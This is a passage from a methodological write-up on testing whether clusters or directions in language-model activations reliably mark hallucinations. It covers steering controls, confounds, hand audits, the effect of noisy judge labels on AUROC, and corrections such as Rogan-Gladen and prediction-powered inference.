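Random directions are a fairly lenient control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the high-variance ones. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which steered models toward various behaviors, added two stricter controls: vectors computed from the same examples by the same procedure but with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real vectors changed behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all three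 controls had effects close to zero.

The size of the steering vector matters too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also tests vectors scaled to the natural difference between two kinds of run. An effect that appears only at ten times that size is weak evidence about how the model normally works. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using paraphrases to check whether the direction depends on phrasing, and matched statements with reversed labels to check whether it depends on sentence form.

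Kazei's steering experiment has most of these controls. Kazei took the direction from a probe that separates refusals from false answers, added it once at the last token of the prompt, and used a judge model to assess the resulting answers. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a vector 0.31 times as long as the average activation turned 30% of the 30 false answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 7% for two random directions of the same length. At 0.92 times the average activation length, the probe direction turned 40% into refusals, but the random directions turned up to 20%. An earlier run turned 87% of false answers into refusals, with vectors 6 to 25 times as long as the activations.

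In Qwen3-1.7B, the direction seems to control how an answer opens and little else. Pushing the activation along it by 0.9 times the activation's length made 97% of the false answers open like a refusal, usually with "As". Only 30% ended as refusals, because the model often wrote "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without pushing its activations, had about the same effect.

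Pushing the other way turned 77% of Qwen's refusals into false answers, but 93% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. The push removed the model's tendency to decline, so it answered questions it would otherwise have declined, and usually got them wrong. The test needs to count refusals, correct answers and false answers separately, because someone who reported only the 77% figure could present the vector as a hallucination direction.

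Kazei also tried pushing activations along the direction that best predicted correctness. Pushing either way had similar effects, mostly on the same few questions, and showed no sign of making the model more knowledgeable.

A direction can also be good for detection but useless for steering. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues' logistic regression detected hallucinations much better than the mean shift did, but in their steering pilot, only the mean shift clearly affected multiple-choice accuracy. Steering along the regression's direction left accuracy between 32.5% and 33.0%, within the 32.1% to 34.2% range that ten random directions produced. A region that fails this test can therefore still work as a detector. The failure suggests that the region reflects something the model has computed but doesn't determine the answer.

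Copying activations between runs has its own controls. In Akarlar's experiment, copying an activation from a correct run of the same prompt corrected 33.3% of hallucinated runs. The two controls, copying from a correct run of a different prompt and copying from another hallucinated run, each corrected 12.5%. These are the right comparisons, but 33.3% was the best result from 28 layers, with 24 trials at each. The average over all layers was 16.0%, only slightly higher than the controls.

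### Agreement with other signals

A region is more convincing if a different kind of evidence points to the same answers. The best evidence comes from tasks that a program can check. A calculator can check any number of multiplication problems, and unit tests can check code. The researcher can then compare failure rates inside and outside the region on problems of similar difficulty, such as multiplications with the same number of digits.

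Checking arithmetic answers and running code tests still produce labels, though without human annotation, and only for tasks that can be checked automatically. A region that predicts arithmetic mistakes may not predict wrong birthplaces. Code that fails its tests may also contain an ordinary bug rather than a hallucination, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

Citations are closer to ordinary factual claims, and a catalog can confirm many of them. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) studies references that models wrote and trains a separate probe for each citation field, since models get author lists wrong more often than some other fields. Some references can't be checked, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) excluded 230 citations for this reason. It also tested whether fabricated citations came from harder questions. Its measure of difficulty separated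 fabricated citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.504, which is about chance, so difficulty as measured there isn't the explanation.

For open-ended questions, researchers usually compare the region with answer consistency. They ask each question ten times and check whether answers in the region vary more than matched answers outside it. Agreement between region membership and answer consistency is encouraging only if the two could easily have disagreed.

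Suppose a model answers 800 questions on familiar topics and 200 on unfamiliar ones. The region and the consistency check each flag 10% of the familiar answers and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, or 240 answers. Within each group, they flag answers independently of each other and of whether the answers are true. If the two signals were also independent across all 1,000 answers, they would share about 58 flagged answers. They share 136 (8 familiar and 128 unfamiliar), which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. All of the agreement beyond chance arises because both signals flag unfamiliar topics more often, so it doesn't show that the two methods confirm each other. Kappa calculated separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions would be 0 in both groups.

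The same problem affects answers that neither signal flags. Consistency checks and probes are both poor at detecting Cheang and colleagues' association errors, so both can easily miss a misconception. Adding a third signal with the same weakness wouldn't help.

Two signals can also agree on answers that aren't hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested existing detectors on answers that vary between samples, on confident inventions, and on versions of "I don't know". Detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest scores to the "I don't know" answers, which aren't hallucinations, and in one setting they missed half of the confident inventions. A region that matches such a detector may be picking out "I don't know" answers, like the cluster of refusals in Qwen3-1.7B.

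### A stable cluster that fails matching

Suppose a researcher records a model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions and clusters the activations from a middle layer. One cluster contains 400 answers. Over 20 pairs of resampled question sets, the average adjusted Rand index is 0.93 and this cluster's overlap is 0.90. The results are similar with new seeds and in adjacent layers.

The researcher then asks each question ten more times and counts an answer as inconsistent if fewer than half of the new answers agree with it. In the cluster, 60% of answers are inconsistent, compared with 22.5% outside it. At this point the cluster looks like a hallucination region, because it is stable and a second signal supports it.

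A classifier on text features then shows that the cluster is full of obscure subjects. Sorting subjects into obscure and well known by page views gives these counts:

| Subject | Answers in the cluster | Inconsistent | Answers outside | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 360 | 234 (65%) | 240 | 156 (65%) |
| Well known | 40 | 6 (15%) | 1,360 | 204 (15%) |
| All | 400 | 240 (60%) | 1,600 | 360 (22.5%) |

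Whether the subject is obscure predicts cluster membership with an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.88. The researcher therefore pairs answers in the cluster with answers outside it from the same row. Only 240 obscure answers are outside the cluster, which limits the matching to 280 pairs. Among the paired answers, 162 of the 280 inside the cluster and 162 of the 280 outside it are inconsistent, so the difference falls from 37.5 percentage points to zero.

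Membership in the cluster still indicates that a question concerns an obscure subject, but a page-view count provides nearly the same information without access to the model. Neither distinguishes the cluster's 234 inconsistent answers about obscure subjects from its 126 consistent ones.

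## Checking a region with few or unreliable labels

Without labels, none of the checks so far can measure what share of a region's answers are false. Some theory suggests that labeled errors are hard to replace. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified setting, a detector given only correct examples usually can't succeed, while one also given labeled errors always can.

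### Why correct examples aren't enough

Their formal setup starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these worlds is real. The detector receives true statements about the real world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model can write a given statement. After each step, it outputs a guess about whether the language model hallucinates, meaning that it can write at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if, after some step, all its guesses are right.

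Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the same examples would eventually reveal which world is real. That is difficult because a true statement rules out only the worlds where it is false, so no number of them can rule out a world where they are all true and some other statements are too.

Suppose the statements are numbered. In world *n*, only the first *n* statements are true, and in one further world they all are. The language model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. An adversary can keep supplying new statements until the detector guesses that the model doesn't hallucinate, which it must eventually do or it would fail in the world where everything is true. The adversary then repeats old statements until the detector changes its guess, which it must also do, because those statements might be the only true ones. By alternating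 between the two, the adversary can keep the detector from settling on an answer.

The paper's example of an impossible case is wrong, although this doesn't affect the theorem. In the example, one possible world contains the multiples of 1, another contains the multiples of 2, and so on. A detector can identify the real world by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If the real world contains the even numbers, the divisor becomes 2 by the time the number 2 appears, and stays 2 after that.

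With labeled errors, the detector eventually sees every possible statement marked true or false. It only has to check whether the model can write any of the statements marked false. If the model hallucinates, the detector will eventually find a false statement that the model can write.

This strategy is a lookup, so it doesn't show how many labels a practical detector needs or whether it would generalize to statements nobody has labeled. The task also differs from monitoring, because current models are already known to hallucinate sometimes and a monitor has to identify which answers are false. The theory leaves out prompts and activations, and it assumes that every label is right. Karbasi and colleagues leave the case of mislabeled errors open.

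*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as showing that automatic detection is impossible without both correct and incorrect examples, and uses it to support training the CLAP probe on labels. The theorem is weaker than that, because it allows exceptions and doesn't rule out that activations contain information the true statements lack. But it applies to the idea behind anomaly detection. A set of correct answers doesn't show where the boundary with incorrect answers lies, so a method that uses only correct answers needs a further assumption, such as that false answers have unusual activations. Testing that assumption requires at least a few labeled errors.

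### Auditing a region by hand

A few hundred labels are often enough for a useful test. The researcher draws random answers from inside and outside the region, mixes them, and has someone label them without knowing which group each came from. If 60 of 100 answers inside the region are false, compared with 20 of 100 outside it, the difference is 0.40. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

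where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. This gives 0.40 ± 0.12, or about 0.28 to 0.52. With only 25 answers from each group, the interval would be about 0.15 to 0.65. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so the researcher should draw only one answer per question.

A region with a much higher error rate than the rest doesn't necessarily contain most of the errors. For example, if a region holds 10% of all answers, and 60% of its answers are false compared with 20% elsewhere, then false answers inside the region make up 6% of all answers and those outside make up 18%. A monitor that flagged the whole region would miss three quarters of the hallucinations.

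The cluster of obscure subjects in the previous example could also pass this audit, so the researcher should repeat the audit on answers about equally obscure subjects.

### Regions that look bad by chance

The interval is valid only if the researcher chose the region before seeing the labels. Suppose a clustering algorithm produces 100 clusters of 20 answers each, and every cluster has the same underlying error rate of 20%. A given cluster has about a 1% chance of containing at least 9 false answers, which is an observed error rate of 45% or more. We should therefore expect about one such cluster among the 100, and the chance of finding at least one is about 63%.

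If the researcher picks that cluster and calculates an interval from the same 20 labels, the interval is roughly 23% to 67%. It excludes the true rate of 20%, so the cluster looks like a real hallucination region.

The simplest solution is to choose regions using half of the questions and test them on the other half. All answers to a question should stay in the same half. The researcher assigns the answers from the second half to the existing clusters and labels a sample from the suspicious one. If the cluster stood out by chance, its error rate will probably fall back to around 20%.

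Another option is to use all the data but require stronger evidence. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by 100 clusters gives 0.05%, so a cluster would need at least 12 false answers out of 20 to count. This correction is hard to apply because a researcher has often also tried several layers, token positions and numbers of clusters, which adds to the number of tests. Labels used to choose the settings, as HaloScope's validation labels were, can't also be used for the final test.

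### How wrong labels change AUROC

Many researchers use a judge model to label more answers than people could check. If its mistakes are random, we can calculate how they affect a detector's AUROC. Let *a* be the share of answers labeled hallucinated that are really correct, and *b* the share labeled correct that are really hallucinated. Let *A* be the true AUROC. Now draw one answer from each labeled group:

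| What the two answers really are | Probability | Chance that the one labeled hallucinated scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Both labels are wrong | *ab* | 1 − *A* |
| Both answers are hallucinated | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| Both answers are correct | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5)

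*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a more general version. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as about 0.76 (0.5 + 0.75 × 0.35). Random labeling mistakes pull the score toward 0.5 but, apart from sampling noise, don't change which of two detectors scores higher.

These shares match the noise rates in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), which are the chance that an item's true class differs from its label. They depend on how common each class is, so they differ from the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinations and correctly passes 90% of correct answers. If half of all answers are hallucinated, *a* is 0.11 and *b* is 0.18, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to score 0.75. If only 10% are hallucinated, most of the judge's hallucination labels are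 wrong (*a* = 0.53), and the same detector appears to score 0.66.

The formula also sets a ceiling on a detector's score, which is 0.875 when *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) derives a similar limit on the AUROC any classifier can reach when random labels replace some of the real ones. If a detector scores clearly above the ceiling, the judge's mistakes probably aren't random.

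The derivation assumes that a mislabeled answer gets the same kind of score as other answers of its true class. This fails when the judge and the detector share a bias. For example, a test set might have 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, with half of each group long and half short. A detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5 on this set. If the judge labels short answers correctly but marks every long answer as hallucinated, its hallucinated group has 150 answers, 100 of them long, and its correct group has 50, all short. The detector flags two thirds of the first group and none of the second, so its observed AUROC is (0.667 + 1)/2, or about 0.83, while the formula predicts 0.5.

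### Labels based on word overlap

ROUGE, which measures word overlap, has almost exactly this bias. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below the usual cutoff of 0.3, whether or not they were right, because extra words dilute the overlap with a short reference answer.

The paper's figures imply that 70 of its 200 human-checked answers were hallucinated. ROUGE marked 167 answers as hallucinated, of which 67 were and 100 were correct. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also identified 67 of the hallucinations but wrongly marked only 24 correct answers. The paper's text describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, but its results table shows the opposite.

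If ROUGE's mistakes were random, switching to the more accurate judge should raise the score of any detector that works at all. These are average AUROCs over three sets of questions:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
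| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Three of these detectors improved for Llama, but all of them got worse for Mistral, so ROUGE's mistakes must have favored them. Answer length is the likely reason for EigenScore, whose scores had a correlation of 0.89 with length for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. Length doesn't obviously explain the drop for perplexity, which correlated negatively with length for Mistral.

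The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is about 31%.

Switching to a judge may not remove the length bias. With labels from a judge and a prompt that included example answers, using the average length of ten sampled answers to detect Mistral's hallucinations gave an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore. Some of that 0.713 may come from the judge's bias, since Valjakka and colleagues found that extra detail can lead a judge to mark correct answers as hallucinated. But longer answers may also be false more often, because they contain more claims. Refusals also count as hallucinations in these scores, whereas Li and colleagues leave them out.

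### Probes trained on a judge's labels

Biased labels are a bigger problem when they also train the detector. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, some of which the accompanying passage doesn't answer. It labeled each response in two ways, neither of which involved people:

- A set of rules accepted a response if it contained a reference answer or was similar enough to one. For unanswerable questions, the rules accepted only a refusal.
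- A judge model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, decided whether the passage supported the response.

The probes in the main experiments learned only from the judge's labels, although the paper presents its method as combining several signals. On 5,000 held-out responses, a probe that averages activations over all layers and tokens reached an AUROC of 0.744. The best probe, a small transformer that combines tokens within each layer and then combines the layers, reached 0.858.

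These scores measure how well the probes predict Mistral's verdicts. If Mistral's mistakes are random, the best probe's true AUROC is higher than 0.858, but if the mistakes depend on answer length, it could be lower. The probes could easily detect length, because the researchers padded each response's activations with zeros up to 96 tokens, so shorter answers have more zeros. The paper compares the probes with text-similarity scores but not with a detector based on length.

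*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* suggests having people check the responses on which the two kinds of label disagree. These responses were often close to a reference answer but went beyond what the passage supported. Checking them is a good way to find the judge's faults, but estimating how often the judge is wrong overall requires a random sample, or at least weights that correct for how the researcher selected the responses.

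### Correcting a hallucination rate

A judge's mistakes also distort the share of answers that it marks as hallucinated. Let θ be the true share, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of hallucinations it catches) and *q*₀ its specificity (the share of correct answers it passes). The share it marks as hallucinated is

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

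θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 marks 40% of a region's answers as hallucinated, the corrected rate is 0.30/0.70, or about 43%.

This judge overstates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar example for accuracy, in which the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. That judge overstates a model's accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above. Judges therefore tend to understate differences between models and between regions. If the true hallucination rates are 60% inside a region and 20% outside it, the judge in our example would report 52% and 24%, reducing the difference from 40 percentage points to 28.

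The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the region and the answers used to measure them. Suppose the region contains mostly long answers, and the judge's specificity on those is 0.7, compared with 0.9 on ordinary answers. If it marks 40% of the long answers as hallucinated, the true rate is only 0.10/0.50, or 20%, but a correction using the specificity of 0.9 would give 43%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that when researchers measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to several models, the corrected rates can be biased and can even reverse a comparison between models.

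A weak judge also makes the corrected rate very noisy, because the formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. Sampling error in *p* grows by a factor of about 1.4 when this number is 0.7, and by a factor of 5 when it is 0.2.

### Combining a few human labels with many from a judge

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large number of answers, people label a small random sample from the same region, and the judge labels that sample too. The estimate is

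judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 40% of 10,000 answers as hallucinated. On a separate sample of 200, it marks 42% and people mark 45%. The judge's rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 43%. The human rate of 45% is probably a little high for the larger set, because the judge marked a higher percentage of answers as hallucinated in the sample.

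This works even if the judge is biased, because the sample measures the bias directly. A tuned version also controls how much the judge contributes:

human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is guaranteed to be no larger than when using human labels alone.

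Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applying their formulas to this example, with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, gives the following:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, using the 200 labels to measure the judge's errors | ±7.0 points |
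| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.7) | ±4.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller large-sample variance than this correction. With the best λ, it makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 390 would be without a judge. This is a useful gain, but the 10,000 judge labels don't come close to replacing 10,000 human ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the judge's error rates come from an earlier study and nobody can label answers from the new region, provided that those error rates still apply.

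A researcher auditing a region should make separate estimates for answers inside and outside it. If the judge is harsher on the region's long answers, the human labels from inside the region will show this.

The same idea works for AUROC, even when the judge and the detector share a bias. In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) start with the AUROC from the human labels and add a weighted correction. The correction is the AUROC from predicted labels on all the data minus the AUROC from predicted labels on the human-labeled sample. Suppose a detector scores 0.78 on the sample with human labels, but with judge labels it scores 0.80 on the sample and 0.76 on all the answers. The sample was probably easier than average, and with a weight of 0.6 the estimate becomes 0.78 − 0.6 × 0.04, or about 0.756. A shared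 bias inflates both judge-based scores, so subtracting one from the other largely removes it. Zou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and wine ratings, not on hallucination detectors, and its guarantees apply to large samples.

People usually have to choose the sample at random. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results. A researcher who keeps labeling whichever cluster looks worst so far needs one of the newer versions that allow earlier results to guide the choice.

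None of these methods corrects errors in the human labels. If the annotators believe a popular misconception, they will mark it as correct, and the judge may well make the same mistake. For a region that might contain misconceptions, having annotators check 100 answers against reliable sources is better than having them label 200 from memory.
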